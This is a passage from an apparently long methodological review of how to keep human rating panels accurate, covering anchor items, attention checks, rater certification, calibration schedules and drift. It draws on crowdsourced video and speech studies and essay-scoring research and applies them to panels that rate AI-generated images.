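An earlier study, *A crowdsourcing approach to video quality assessment* (Naderi and Cutler, 2022), shows what failing an anchor indicates about a rater. Online workers rated videos that already had laboratory scores, and Naderi and Cutler compared the submissions that passed every check with those that failed particular ones.

| Submissions | Ratings per clip | Correlation with laboratory scores |
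|---|---|---|
| Passed every check | 104 | 0.96 |
| Failed the anchor | 17 | 0.57 |
| Failed a screen-brightness check | 17 | 0.89 |
| Gave the same score to many clips in a row | 6 | 0.29 |

Failing the anchor was a sign of poor work. The extra noise in averages of fewer ratings explains little of the gap between 0.96 and 0.57, since single runs of the study, with about 21 accepted ratings per clip, still reached correlations of 0.92 to 0.96.

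The failed submissions were a minority, so removing them may not improve a study's results much. Naderi and Cutler ran the test without attention clips, which are videos with a message asking the rater to choose a particular score, but they did not run it without anchors. Without the clips, the correlation with the laboratory scores fell from 0.95 to 0.92, and the share of videos with significantly different scores rose from 16% to 29%. They report the fall in correlation as significant, but the correlation had varied by more than that across five runs of the same complete test. One run of each version is therefore not enough to show whether removing the clips caused the drop.

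A study of speech quality offers a cleaner comparison. In *Effect of Trapping Questions on the Reliability of Speech Quality Judgments*, Naderi, Polzehl and colleagues (2015) had 179 workers, assigned by a platform to four groups, rate the sound quality of 200 recordings. One group had no checks. In another, a recorded message sometimes interrupted a recording to explain that careful work mattered and ask for a particular answer. The correlation with laboratory scores was 0.886 without checks and 0.909 with the message, and the typical error fell from 0.426 to 0.375 points on a five-point scale.

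The researchers rejected only two responses in the message group, so removing bad data can hardly explain the gain. They suggest that the message motivated people by telling them their work was valued. A third group had a more demanding check, which led to 46 rejections, and its correlation was also 0.909.

However, the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The message group's margin of error overlapped with the laboratory's for 35 of 50 kinds of sound damage, compared with 27 of 50 in the group without checks. The reported p-value of 0.023 comes from a test that treats the second group's rate as known exactly. A test that allows for chance in both groups gives a p-value of about 0.10.

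Checks remove little when most raters are already careful. In *SCOOTER* (2025), 187 people judged whether images were real or modified on a scale from −2 to +2. The average ratings never moved by more than about 0.04 points across many combinations of stricter and looser filters for inattention. Naderi and Cutler likewise expected their checks to look redundant with a dedicated group of workers and proper equipment. An expert panel is more like that group than an open crowd, so catching careless raters should help less than the crowd studies suggest.

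### Anchors that teach

Anchors can also improve the raters themselves. At Amazon, Hettiachchi and colleagues asked workers to draw a box around every face in 140 photographs, each containing 1 to 14 faces. All the workers had already qualified for this kind of task, and a separate group used each method.

The score for a face was the area shared by the worker's box and the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes covered. If both boxes are 100 pixels square and the worker's is 10 pixels too far to the left, the score is 9,000 / 11,000, or 82%. A missed face scored zero.

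| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Baseline: one rate of pay for images with up to 7 faces, another for the rest | 73.7 |
| Pay in proportion to the number of faces | 69.1 |
| Low basic pay, with a bonus afterwards for correct boxes | 59.5 |
| Tasks of up to three faces, marked in advance from the answer key | 67.5 |
| Tasks of up to three faces, marked in advance by other workers | 71.7 |
| Several workers in turn, each adding to or correcting the boxes | 55.6 |
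| One anchor in five images, with feedback after each anchor | 75.5 |

Only the anchors with feedback beat the baseline. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that the bonus failed because workers would not put in effort for money they might not get. Workers who took turns may have declared images finished too early.

None of the failed methods, which changed the pay or the amount of work, showed workers what they were doing wrong. The anchors looked like ordinary images until the worker submitted an answer. The worker then saw the correct boxes beside their own, a score for each, and the number of faces missed. This feedback is probably why the anchors helped, but the experiment can't prove it because no group had hidden anchors without feedback. Simply knowing about the checks may have made people more careful.

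The 1.8-point gain is also uncertain. It is about 2.4 standard errors if every image is treated as independent, but images by the same person are not independent, and only 24 people worked on the baseline.

A later version did much better, averaging 79.3, which is 5.6 points (7.5%) above the baseline. The improvement came mostly from images with many faces. This version showed workers their running accuracy and pay tier. Anyone who failed an anchor immediately got another, and the system blocked workers who failed three in a row if their average was also too low. Because all these changes were introduced together, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from better feedback and how much from the threat of losing work. In a separate comparison, neither warnings nor bonuses significantly changed the other's effect.

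The timing of anchors had little effect on the average score. Workers scored 75.5 when all the anchors came at the start, 75.5 when they came regularly, and 75.7 when they came often at first and then less often. But quality declined during the job among workers who had anchors only at the start, as it did in the baseline group. It held steady in the two groups that kept getting anchors. For a panel that works for weeks, this difference matters more than the averages. Part of the effect may be selection, because many workers in the groups with anchors left after a few tasks.

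A rater who has received feedback on an anchor can't be tested on it again. Appen, a company that runs a crowd-work platform, avoids this by showing each worker each anchor only once. Its guide *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 anchors per job, each with a written reason that workers see if they answer wrongly. According to Appen's *Quality Management*, workers have to stop when they have seen every anchor, so the size of the set limits how much work each worker can do.

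Feedback works best where there is a correct answer, as there is for the position of a face. On a question of taste, it may only teach raters to copy the senior raters' opinion. Appen advises accepting several answers to partly subjective questions, which for a beauty score might mean accepting both 3 and 4. Feedback also lets raters object to a faulty anchor, whereas a mistake in a hidden answer key can go unnoticed for months. Appen's platform pauses a job if too many people miss and contest its anchors.

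A panel can use known-answer items both to teach raters and to test them by keeping two separate sets. Raters get feedback on the first set, mainly in their early weeks, and never learn the answers to the second. Scores on the second set then show whether the teaching carried over to new images.

### Repeated images and known scores

Before these experiments, large rating studies had combined repeated items with items whose scores were known. In *Massive Online Crowdsourced Study of Subjective and Objective Picture Quality*, Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2015) collected more than 350,000 ratings of 1,162 ordinary photographs from over 8,100 people. Each person rated 43 test images with a slider from 1 to 100. Five of the images appeared twice, and another five had scores from an earlier laboratory study.

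The researchers rejected anyone whose two ratings differed by more than 20 points on at least three of the five repeated images. They chose 20 because it was roughly the standard deviation of different people's ratings of the same image in a pilot with 300 workers. The limit is lenient because that figure includes differences in taste and strictness between people, which don't affect one person's repeated ratings.

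Simple arithmetic gives the rule's expected failure rates. Someone who places the slider at random will give ratings more than 20 points apart on 64% of repeats and fail the check about 75% of the time. A rater whose random error has a standard deviation of 10 points will fail 3% of the time, and one with a standard deviation of 15 points will fail 23% of the time.

The study's rejection rules removed 134 people, or 1.6%. Even if all of them were clicking at random, and the check catches three quarters of random clickers, there would be only about 180 in the whole pool. The rejections can therefore have had little effect on the final scores. Those scores were very reliable. When Ghadiyaram and Bovik split the raters of each image into random halves, the two sets of averages had a rank correlation of 0.99. On the five known images, the study's scores had a correlation of 0.985 with the laboratory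 scores and differed from them by an average of 4.65 points.

Much of this reliability came from the number of ratings, about 175 per image. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a correlation of 0.99 between halves of about 87 raters implies a reliability of only about 0.52 for a single rater. The comparison with the laboratory used just five images, which everyone in the study rated, so individual errors could average out over thousands of ratings.

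In *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment*, Ying, Ghadiyaram and Bovik (2022) used a similar design for 2,320 video-call clips with sound. No suitable clips with known scores existed, so they first ran a pilot on 90 videos and picked five that covered a wide range of quality. Each task of 90 videos included these five videos and five repeats. They removed people whose repeated ratings correlated poorly, but don't report the threshold or how many people they removed.

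A correlation over five pairs is a very rough measure. If a rater's true correlation is 0.8, the observed one could easily fall anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.99. Counting large differences, as in the photograph study, is cruder but easier to justify with so few repeats.

The ratings that remained had a median correlation of 0.845 with the known scores. Scores from random halves of the raters had a correlation of 0.765, which Ying and colleagues call a high degree of agreement. With 34 ratings per video, that correlation implies a reliability of about 0.87 for the full average but only 0.16 for one rater. The single-rater figure is less than a third of the one for photographs, even though the checks were similar. The videos may have been more alike, or raters may have differed in how they weighed picture and sound.

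Strict rules for a handful of repeats can also remove good raters. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) had planned to screen people on six repeated images, scored from 1 to 5, but dropped the plan because normal variation in people's scores would have excluded too many attentive participants. It compared each person with the other raters' averages instead, which still removed more than a third of the participants in one of the tasks. *Unifying Image Quality Assessment Datasets* (2026) used a more flexible rule, which scales the permitted difference to the spread of the rater's own scores, and removed 2 of 42 people.

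### Refreshing the anchors

Ghadiyaram and Bovik could show everyone the same five known images because each person took part only once. A panel that works for months needs its anchor set refreshed, because raters can come to recognise a small set that is reused.

The pass rate doesn't show when an anchor set has stopped working, because it stays high if raters recognise the items. A better warning sign is a rater who does very well on the anchors but agrees poorly with colleagues on ordinary images. This pattern made Naderi and Cutler suspicious of their old set.

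New anchors require relatively few ratings. If 22 people rate 1,000 images each and see 5 anchors per 100 images, a set of 50 anchors is large enough that nobody sees the same one twice. Setting reference scores for 50 new images with nine independent ratings each takes 450 ratings, about 2% of the panel's 22,000 ratings.

Replacing all the anchors at once would make it hard to compare results before and after, because the new ones might be harder. Organisers can instead replace half of them and use the old and new halves together for a while. If one rater's accuracy falls on both halves, the rater has probably got worse. If everyone does worse on the new half, either those images are harder or raters had come to know the old ones. Organisers can find out which by asking a few qualified raters who have seen neither half to score both. The retired anchors can still be used for training, where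 raters are supposed to see the answers.

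## Experiments on certifying and re-certifying raters in essay scoring

Testing companies have long employed raters to score essays, work much like that of an expert image panel. The raters apply written criteria on a graded scale, often for weeks at a time. Some of the essays have reference scores, so researchers can measure raters' accuracy as well as their agreement with each other. Raters take a certification test before they start. On a six-point scale, they might have to match the reference score exactly on at least 25 of 50 essays and be off by more than one point on no more than two. Many programmes then give a shorter calibration test before every shift.

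An essay rater may score hundreds of answers to one question under the same criteria, whereas an image rater regularly meets new prompts and new kinds of flaws from new generators. Essay studies may therefore overstate how well a test predicts later work on images. They also provide little evidence about raters who click too fast, because essays take longer to rate. Novices in one of the experiments below needed about 84 seconds per essay, compared with 12 to 25 seconds per image in the pilot by Otani and colleagues.

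### How well a test predicts later work

Ricker-Pedley (2011), in *An Examination of the Link Between Rater Calibration Performance and Subsequent Scoring*, asked 45 raters to score a 75-essay calibration test and then another 100 essays that stood in for normal work. The essays came from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an American admissions test for postgraduate study, and all had vetted reference scores. Raters who did better on the test also scored the later essays more accurately. Longer tests were more reliable and predicted later accuracy better, but even 10-essay tests correlated reasonably well with it. For 87% of raters, the 10-essay test gave the same classification as the 75-essay test.

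Whether 87% agreement between the short and long tests is good depends on how many raters passed. If nine in ten pass each test, two unrelated tests will still agree on 82% of raters (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If half pass, unrelated tests will agree on 50%, and 87% is impressive. The figure doesn't measure how well the short test predicts raters' later work, and the long test it is compared with also misclassifies some raters.

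Ricker-Pedley also tried a stricter rule that allowed raters no discrepant scores, which in essay scoring are usually scores more than one point away from the reference. Results under this rule correlated better with later exact agreement, but the shorter tests classified raters much less accurately.

The likely reason is that large errors are rare. A rater who makes one on 2% of essays has an 18% chance of making at least one in a test of 10 essays and a 78% chance in a test of 75, so the same person will usually pass the short test and fail the long one. A panel that wants to count large errors can allow more of them in longer tests, or add up each rater's large errors over several tests.

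Large errors also predicted accuracy in live scoring. In *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, Palermo (2022) analysed 644,670 scores that 1,329 raters gave to hidden anchor items in an American school test. The items were short written answers worth 0 to 2 points. To qualify, raters had to match the reference score on at least 70% of the answers in one of two 10-answer sets, and a two-point error meant failing that set.

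Raters who made a two-point error in one set but qualified on the other later had an average error 0.02 points larger than their colleagues' (95% interval 0.013 to 0.028). That difference is about an eighth of the overall average error of 0.16 points. Exact agreement on the test was a weaker predictor of later accuracy. A rater with 90% agreement would later be at most about 0.02 points closer to the reference scores than one with 70%. Education, scoring experience and a current teaching job made no detectable difference.

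The test may still have been useful despite these weak relationships. Palermo's data excluded everyone who had failed it, and a test can keep out poor raters without being able to rank those who pass. But this test was lenient. Leaving aside the rule on large errors, a rater who is right only half the time has a 31% chance of qualifying on one of two such sets.

In *Rater Certification Tests*, Attali (2019) argues, with supporting data, that certification tests should be expected to have relatively low reliability. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, Raczynski (2014) found that trained raters on an American state writing test matched the reference score for an essay's ideas about 71% of the time. His estimate of the variation between raters implies a standard deviation of only about four percentage points in their true accuracy, which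 shows how low a certification test's reliability can be.

With so little variation between raters, most of the differences in results on a short test come from luck. A 10-essay test would have a reliability of about 0.08, so only about 8% of the variance in results would come from real differences between raters. A 75-essay test would reach 0.38. If the candidates' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 15 points, as it might in an unscreened crowd, a 10-essay test would reach about 0.55. A short test can therefore help in choosing among applicants even if it is nearly useless for comparing raters who have worked on a panel for months.

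### Half an hour of training

A certification test can also teach raters the scale if they see the reference score after each answer. In an experiment with a college-level writing test, 48 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, none with substantial grading experience, took a combined training session and test. They could consult the criteria and examples, but most spent under five minutes on them. They then scored 20 essays and received immediate feedback on each score. The whole session took 32 minutes on average.

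Candidates earned three points for each exact match and one point for each score that was off by one, for a maximum of 60. The pass mark was 38, which a candidate could reach with 10 exact matches and 8 scores that were off by one. Eighteen people passed, and 14 of them then scored 100 more essays without feedback. The table compares these 14 with 16 raters who had each worked on the writing test for at least nine months and scored thousands of essays.

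| | Newly trained raters | Experienced raters |
|---|---|---|
| Median points on the 20 test essays | 42 | 48 |
| Median correlation with reference scores | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Share of score variance from real differences between essays | 62% | 64% |
| Share from differences in strictness between raters | 5% | 10% |
| Remaining variance | 34% | 27% |

The reference scores were the averages of the 16 experienced raters' scores, which favours that group. But each rater contributed only a sixteenth of the average, and a rough calculation from the variances suggests that this raised the group's correlation with the reference scores by only about 0.02. The experienced raters really did order the essays more consistently, while the newcomers differed less from one another in strictness.

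These two differences almost cancel out if each essay goes to a different rater. If every rater scores every essay, strictness no longer affects the ranking, and the Spearman–Brown formula implies that about 13 newcomers would be as reliable as 10 raters with months of experience.

The newcomers' points on the 20 test essays predicted how closely their later scores followed the reference scores, with a correlation of 0.73, even though the weakest candidates were already gone. With only 14 people, the 95% interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.91.

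The experiment can't show whether the 14 learned the scale from the 20 essays or were good judges of writing from the start, because no group took the test without feedback. They also finished all their scoring within 30 hours of the training, so the results don't show whether newcomers would keep to the standard for months.

Under the test's scoring rule, a candidate could do about as well as the median by giving every essay a 4, and a test for an image panel could easily have the same weakness. Experienced raters gave 42% of essays a 4 and another 47% a 3 or a 5. With that mix, a candidate using this strategy would average 20 × (3 × 0.42 + 1 × 0.47) = 34.6 points, compared with the median candidate's 35, and would have roughly a one-in-four chance of passing. The people who passed evidently did not do this, since their scores varied more than those of the experienced raters. Including more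 items with very high and very low reference scores would make the strategy fail.

Scored examples may be enough for people with relevant experience to apply a rating scale. Davis (2014) studied experienced teachers who rated a speaking test. In the first session, before they had received training or seen the scoring criteria, their strictness and internal consistency were already typical of working raters. Davis suggests that the example responses in that session may have been enough for them to apply the scale. After training, they agreed more with one another and with the reference scores.

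### Training alone or in a group

Group discussion takes more of everyone's time than studying alone, so it is worthwhile only if it produces better raters. Raczynski tested whether it does by randomly assigning 66 raters to one of the two methods. Both groups studied the same 18 scored examples and scored the same 10 practice essays for each of four criteria. One group discussed the essays together with a trainer, while raters in the other group worked at their own pace and each met individually with a trainer twice.

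The 62 who finished then scored 50 essays from 1 to 5 on each criterion. The table shows how often they gave exactly the reference score, with rates converted from the log-odds in Raczynski's models.

| Criterion | Self-paced training | Group training | Difference in points, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 71.3% | 71.1% | −0.2 ± 4.0 |
| Organisation | 75.8% | 76.3% | 0.5 ± 3.2 |
| Style | 72.8% | 74.2% | 1.4 ± 4.2 |
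| Conventions (grammar and usage) | 71.1% | 74.6% | 3.5 ± 3.5 |

Raczynski concludes that the self-paced method was as effective as group training. The data rule out a large advantage for group training, but not one of three or four points. He calculated that the study had only about a 20% chance of detecting a small effect. The margins of error also don't account for differences between trainers, and each method had only three cohorts of raters.

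The gain for conventions was statistically significant at the usual threshold. Raczynski discounts it because it was no longer significant in a model that allowed for the difficulty of the essays. But the estimate fell only from 0.18 to 0.17 on the log-odds scale, and it became less certain partly because in the new model it described only the essays on which all the experts had agreed. A better reason to doubt the gain is that it may be due to chance. If none of the differences were real and the tests were independent, a study that tests four criteria would have a 19% chance of at least one significant result.

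Most self-paced raters finished in six hours, while group training took nine. For a panel of 22 people, self-paced training would save about 66 hours of raters' time. If the panel rates enough images, even a three-point gain in accuracy from group training could be worth more than the time saved. Raters in both groups had worked on at least one earlier scoring project, and novices might benefit more from discussion.

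Essay difficulty mattered far more than the training method. Four experts had scored each essay independently, and Raczynski kept only the essays on which at least three agreed. Self-paced raters matched the majority's score for ideas 79% of the time when all four experts agreed and 63% of the time when one disagreed. Similarly, in Palermo's data, differences between individual answers accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, and differences between raters for only 3%.

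A certification test that uses only images that all the senior raters agree on will overstate how accurate people are in ordinary work. Including the same share of contested images in every test is one way to keep successive tests equally hard.

### Comparisons with untrained raters

Raczynski's study had no untrained group, so its results don't show how much either method helped. Older experiments on judging job performance did include one. Raczynski reviews a 1980 study in which Bernardin and Pence randomly assigned 72 students to three groups before they rated teachers. One group learned to avoid suspicious patterns, such as giving too many high scores or similar scores on every criterion. The second studied the criteria with examples of low, middling and high performance, and the third had no training.

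The students who had learned to avoid suspicious patterns gave fewer high scores, but their ratings were less accurate than the untrained group's. Pulakos found a similar result in 1984 with 108 students who rated videos of managers. Ratings were most accurate after training with scored examples and least accurate after training that only warned about patterns. In a 1994 review of 29 studies, Woehr and Huffcutt concluded that training with examples had a large positive effect on accuracy.

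Image panels could easily make the mistake of training raters to produce a particular pattern of scores. When a new model draws nearly every image well, most of the scores should be 4s and 5s. A rater told to use the whole scale may start giving 2s to images that don't deserve them. The scores would then be more varied but less accurate.

### How often to repeat the test

Some programmes have repeated their checks several times a day. In the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American pupils, teams of raters generally scored a calibration set at the start of a shift and after any break of more than 15 minutes, such as lunch. According to NAEP's *Calibration of Scoring Raters* (2007), the procedure for new questions worked like this:

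1. The supervisor reviewed answers from a pool of 300 for each question, together with the scores that raters had already given them.
2. The supervisor chose answers that had the right score and would help keep the team on track, and put them into sets, usually of five to ten.
3. Every rater on the team scored the same set.
4. The supervisor looked at a reliability report for that set alone.

Sets this small can't measure one person's accuracy, because the result on 10 answers has a standard error of 13 percentage points for a rater who is right 80% of the time. Small sets are better at revealing a shared misunderstanding. If seven of ten raters miss the same answer, the supervisor can explain that answer to the whole team before they go on. The supervisor took the answers from those that raters had already scored correctly, which probably left out many of the hardest and so limits even this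 use.

*Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) examined whether calibration improves accuracy and whether calibrating less often reduces it. In the study, 46 experienced raters each scored up to 630 essays on one of two types of GRE question. The effect of calibrating on the first day lasted through at least three scoring days. Wendler and colleagues conclude that daily calibration may be unnecessary for these questions and that less frequent tests are unlikely to reduce accuracy.

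With 46 raters, the study could have missed a small loss in accuracy. Suppose half of them had followed each schedule and their true accuracy had a standard deviation of four points, as in Raczynski's data for ideas. The 95% margin on the difference between schedules would be about ±2.5 points, and a 2.5-point loss would mean 25 more wrong scores per thousand. The mix of scores in the study also differed from what raters may see in live work, and Wendler and colleagues found signs that accuracy depended on the type of question.

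Even so, for a panel with limited hours, the time saved by testing less often could easily justify a loss too small for the study to detect. Two sets of five to ten images on each of five working days would add 50 to 100 test images a week. The raters for *ImagenWorld* could rate at most 200 images a week, so they would spend a fifth to a third of their time on tests. A 10-image set every third working day would add about 17 test images a week.

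Testing less often is harder to justify when the purpose is to catch raters whose work has deteriorated. Wendler and colleagues studied whether raters stay accurate without a daily reminder, and most experienced raters may well do so. A panel still needs to find the few who don't, and their number may grow over a job that lasts months instead of days. Breaks are a separate risk, which Finn, Wendler and colleagues examined in live GRE scoring in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?* (2018).

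An image panel could run a similar experiment at little cost by randomly assigning half its raters to a weekly test and half to a monthly one, then comparing their accuracy on the same hidden anchors. If 11 raters in each half saw 50 anchors each and their true accuracy again varied by four points, the margin on the difference would be about ±6 points at an average accuracy of 80%. The experiment could then show whether accuracy declines seriously under monthly tests, but it could not reliably detect a small gain from weekly ones. Several panels could pool their results to narrow the margin.

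## Drift and retest results in panels followed over time

Comparing test schedules requires an experiment, but organisers can check whether raters change over time by having them re-rate items they have already rated. For generated images, *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) includes a retest after six months. Essay-scoring programmes have followed far more raters, mostly without a control group.

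### One rater after six months

The study's aim was to build automatic scorers of how well generated images represent disabled people. One community lead from each of three disability organisations, two in Kenya and one in the United States, rated images from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). The planned set for each community was 300 images, made by three models from 100 prompts. Six months later, the lead for a Kenyan organisation of people with vision impairments rated some of the images again.

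The two rounds had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.54. This version of kappa takes the size of each disagreement into account:

κ = 1 − Σ(i − j)²Oᵢⱼ / Σ(i − j)²Eᵢⱼ

Oᵢⱼ is the share of images that scored i the first time and j the second. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if each round kept its own mix of scores but the two rounds were unrelated. A change of two points counts four times as much as a change of one. The sum in the denominator equals s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)², where s and m are the standard deviation and mean of each round's scores.

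The paper calls a kappa of 0.54 moderate agreement, but many scores can change between rounds at that level. If both rounds had the same mean and a standard deviation of 1 point, the average squared change would be 0.46 × 2 = 0.92. That could result from 10% of scores moving by two points and 52% by one. With a standard deviation of 0.7, the same kappa could result from 45% of scores moving by one point and none by more. Most disagreements in the study were between neighbouring scores.

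The margin of error depends on how many images the lead rated twice. It would be roughly ±0.20 with 50 images and ±0.14 with 100. Donoghue and Sgammato note that kappa can also come out too high or too low if researchers choose which images to re-rate by their first score.

The researchers deliberately used one rater because they wanted someone with the authority to speak for a community, not a sample of individual opinions. The Kenyan lead gained this authority over three months, first through a workshop for 16 visually impaired people and then by consulting more than 50 community members. Adding outside raters might have produced a steadier average, but it would have measured something else. The drawback is that there are no other raters' scores to show whether the lead's standard has shifted.

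The leads also gave one overall score per image, because they could not consistently separate representation from image quality. An image might show a convincing Kenyan market but a badly drawn assistive device. The same lead could notice both features in each round but weigh them differently, and so give the image a different score.

The researchers think the lead had become more discerning. In the examples of changed scores they looked at, the lead had marked down several images for faults missed the first time, such as a blindfold or an implausible use of a cane, and had raised the score of one. They add that the second round was shorter, so the lead may have been able to pay more attention to each image.

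This explanation is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. If the lead had mainly become better at spotting faults, the second scores should have been lower overall, yet the two rounds had broadly similar distributions. Upward changes must therefore have roughly offset downward ones, as random variation would also cause. Overlooking a blindfold once may have been an ordinary lapse of attention.

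A third round after another six months would help to separate the two explanations. If the lead had permanently become more discerning, the third round should agree with the second better than the second did with the first. If the variation were random, agreement should stay about the same. Repeating the ratings after only a few days would also help. If kappa were about 0.54 over that interval too, the six-month figure would not be evidence of drift. This baseline could be modelled on *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, in which a labeller re-rated images after one day and after three and a half days.

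The researchers also use the 0.54 as a reference level for their automatic scorer, which reached 0.24 for the same community on a separate set of images. A scorer could exceed 0.54, because random error in both of the lead's rounds lowers that figure, and a model that perfectly predicted the lead's stable opinion would have no such error. If that opinion had not changed between rounds, the model would have a kappa of about 0.70 with either round (2 × 0.54 / 1.54).

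The retest shows that a committed expert's scores can differ noticeably after six months, but one person's result can't show how common such changes are or how much a typical panel member's scores would differ. The researchers retested the lead who was able to provide more ratings. Even if they had picked the lead at random from all possible raters, seeing a change in one person out of one would be compatible with anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of raters changing.

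### Experience and time away

*Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, Palermo's analysis of hidden anchors in an American school test, provides the most data on change over time. Anchors made up 5% of the answers raters scored. The 1,329 raters scored an average of about 485 anchors each, enough to reveal even modest changes in accuracy.

The raters' average error stayed almost the same over time. The 95% interval for the daily trend rounds to zero at three decimal places, which means the average error of 0.16 changed by less than about 0.013 points over 25 days. Some individual raters improved and others got worse. Evening raters were slightly less accurate than day raters, by 0.012 points, while people working from home did about as well as those on site.

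A flat average error doesn't rule out a change in strictness, because Palermo measured the size of errors and not their direction. Suppose a rater scores 15% of answers one point too high in the first week and 15% one point too low in the fourth. The average error is 0.15 points both times, although the rater's scores have fallen by 0.30 points on average. An image panel that tracks only how often raters match the reference scores could miss the same shift.

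The raters were also constantly supervised. Two people independently scored 15% of the answers, and supervisors used these results and the anchors to decide whose work to inspect and what feedback to give. It is unclear whether accuracy would have stayed flat without this supervision.

Choi and Wolfe (2020), in *The Impact of Operational Scoring Experience and Additional Mentored Training*, followed new essay raters and found instead that their accuracy improved with experience on average, though at different rates. An additional training session raised accuracy on calibration essays by about six percent but had a smaller effect on monitoring essays, which work like anchor items.

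Choi and Wolfe attribute the smaller effect to the calibration test, which was already keeping out inaccurate raters. Suppose, for example, that a rater is right 80% of the time on good days and 50% on bad days, and that the test stops all scoring on bad days. Training then reduces the share of bad days from 30% to 10%.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the calibration test | 71% | 77% |
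| Accuracy on monitoring items | 80% | 80% |
| Days on which the rater may work | 70% | 90% |

Organisers who judge training only by hidden anchors could undervalue it if a test already controls who works each day. Raters who fail the test on a bad day don't score any anchors that day, so their anchor scores show no gain from training, even though they now pass more often and work more days.

The improvement among new raters seems to conflict with Palermo's finding that experience made no difference. This may be partly because Palermo counted anyone with fewer than four earlier projects as inexperienced, which grouped raters who had done three projects with complete beginners. If people learn most in their first weeks, this comparison would miss that improvement. Raters may also have less to learn when scoring short answers worth up to two points than when scoring essays.

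According to Palermo, a 2011 study by Leckie and Baird found that novices, experienced raters and team leaders scored an English essay about equally accurately and changed in similar ways over time. This suggests that new raters may not improve in every programme.

Finn and colleagues studied live GRE scoring and found that accuracy was lower after longer gaps between scoring sessions, the opposite of the effect of practice. Their model related the odds of a correct score to the length of the gap and to other factors, such as the time spent on each essay and the number of consecutive days worked.

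*Applying Cognitive Theory to the Human Essay Rating Process* (Finn, Arslan and Walsh, 2020) extended the work to essays from TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Longer breaks lowered raters' accuracy on both the calibration essays before a session and the hidden anchors during it. The lower accuracy on hidden anchors suggests that a calibration test does not fully restore a rater's accuracy after a break.

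Neither study assigned the gaps at random. People may take long breaks when other work keeps them busy, and being busy could itself make them less accurate when they return. Forgetting is still a natural explanation, and it fits the finding by Wendler and colleagues that the effect of calibration lasted through at least three scoring days. Raters also get no practice during a break. An image panel could reasonably test a rater who has been away for a month before one who has worked every day.

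### Changes in strictness

If each item gets only one rating, a fall in a rater's average score could mean that the rater has become stricter or that the items have got worse. Scores on anchors can show which it is.

Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP® English Literature and Composition*, used this approach in an American examination in which secondary-school students can earn university credit. Highly experienced raters chose benchmark essays and agreed on their scores. Organisers then gave copies to the other raters during live scoring. They also recorded when each rater started and finished each packet of essays so that the researchers could follow changes over time.

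The study looked for changes in raters' strictness, accuracy and use of the scale. A change in scale use means that a rater starts to favour or avoid certain scores, which can leave their average unchanged. For example, a rater who used to give equal numbers of 1s, 3s and 5s and now gives only 3s still has an average of 3, but no longer separates the best images from the worst.

Myford and Wolfe (2009), in *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, found that some raters of the 2002 examination changed significantly in accuracy as scoring went on, while others changed how they used the scale. Because many raters were tested, some of these results may be false alarms.

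Other studies show that strictness can shift within days as well as over years. *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory* (Park, 2011) reviews several of them. Congdon and McQueen followed 16 raters who scored the work of 8,285 primary-school pupils over seven days, and found that individual raters' strictness varied from day to day. In a three-month study of clinical skills tests, McKinley and Boulet found significant drift even among some raters who had seemed stable. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) covers a national English examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' strictness and consistency were unstable, so it was difficult, but not impossible, to predict their behaviour from the previous year.

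This instability limits how long organisers can use an old estimate of strictness to correct new scores. Park reports that Harik and colleagues (2009) tried such corrections on a clinical skills examination. The corrections worked over one to two months, but after five to six months they were ineffective or made the scores worse.

A simple model shows how a correction can do harm. Suppose that strictness varies between raters with a standard deviation of σ, both when organisers measure it and later, and that the two values have a correlation of r. Subtracting the old value leaves an error with variance

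2σ²(1 − r)

Without a correction, the variance is σ², so subtracting the old value helps only if r is above 0.5. The table shows the remaining error if strictness has a standard deviation of half a point.

| Correlation between old and current strictness | No correction | Subtract the old value | Subtract r times the old value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
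| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.48 |

Subtracting only part of the old value is safer, because it never increases the expected error if r is accurate. But organisers need at least two measurements of each rater to estimate r, and by then they also have a more recent value to use.

Changes in strictness may matter less than other kinds of drift if organisers use a statistical model to combine the scores. In Park's simulations, changes in strictness had little effect on how accurately a model sorted essays into score levels, while changes in raters' ability to tell those levels apart had a larger effect. The model estimates each rater's strictness and can allow for it, but it can't recover distinctions that the rater did not make. Averaging raw scores does not correct for changes in strictness.

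### Whether feedback prevents drift

In 2000, Wilson and Case gave raters feedback on their strictness, estimated every half day. Park reports that raters still drifted significantly between periods and that the feedback helped some raters more than others.

In *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, Hoskens and Wilson (2001) planned a comparison with a control group. They estimated how strictly raters scored essays in the Golden State Examination, a Californian school test, over five successive periods. Team leaders, known as table leaders, received the results during the scoring and explained them to their raters.

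Strict and lenient raters both moved towards the average, but the comparison between feedback and control failed. Hoskens and Wilson believed that the cause was contamination among the table leaders, meaning that the control group received some of the treatment. This could happen if leaders with feedback shared what they had learned with other leaders. If control tables receive half the benefit of the feedback, the measured difference will be only half the true effect.

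Because the comparison failed, the feedback may have worked well, a little or not at all. Park's review goes too far in describing this as a controlled test in which the feedback was unsuccessful.

Regression to the mean would make raters with extreme estimates in one period look more ordinary in the next, so movement towards the average doesn't by itself show that raters have become more alike. The spread of the estimates is a better guide. It would shrink if raters really became more alike, but with random error alone it would stay about the same, with different raters looking extreme in each period. If the spread does shrink, the cause could be feedback, practice or discussion between colleagues.

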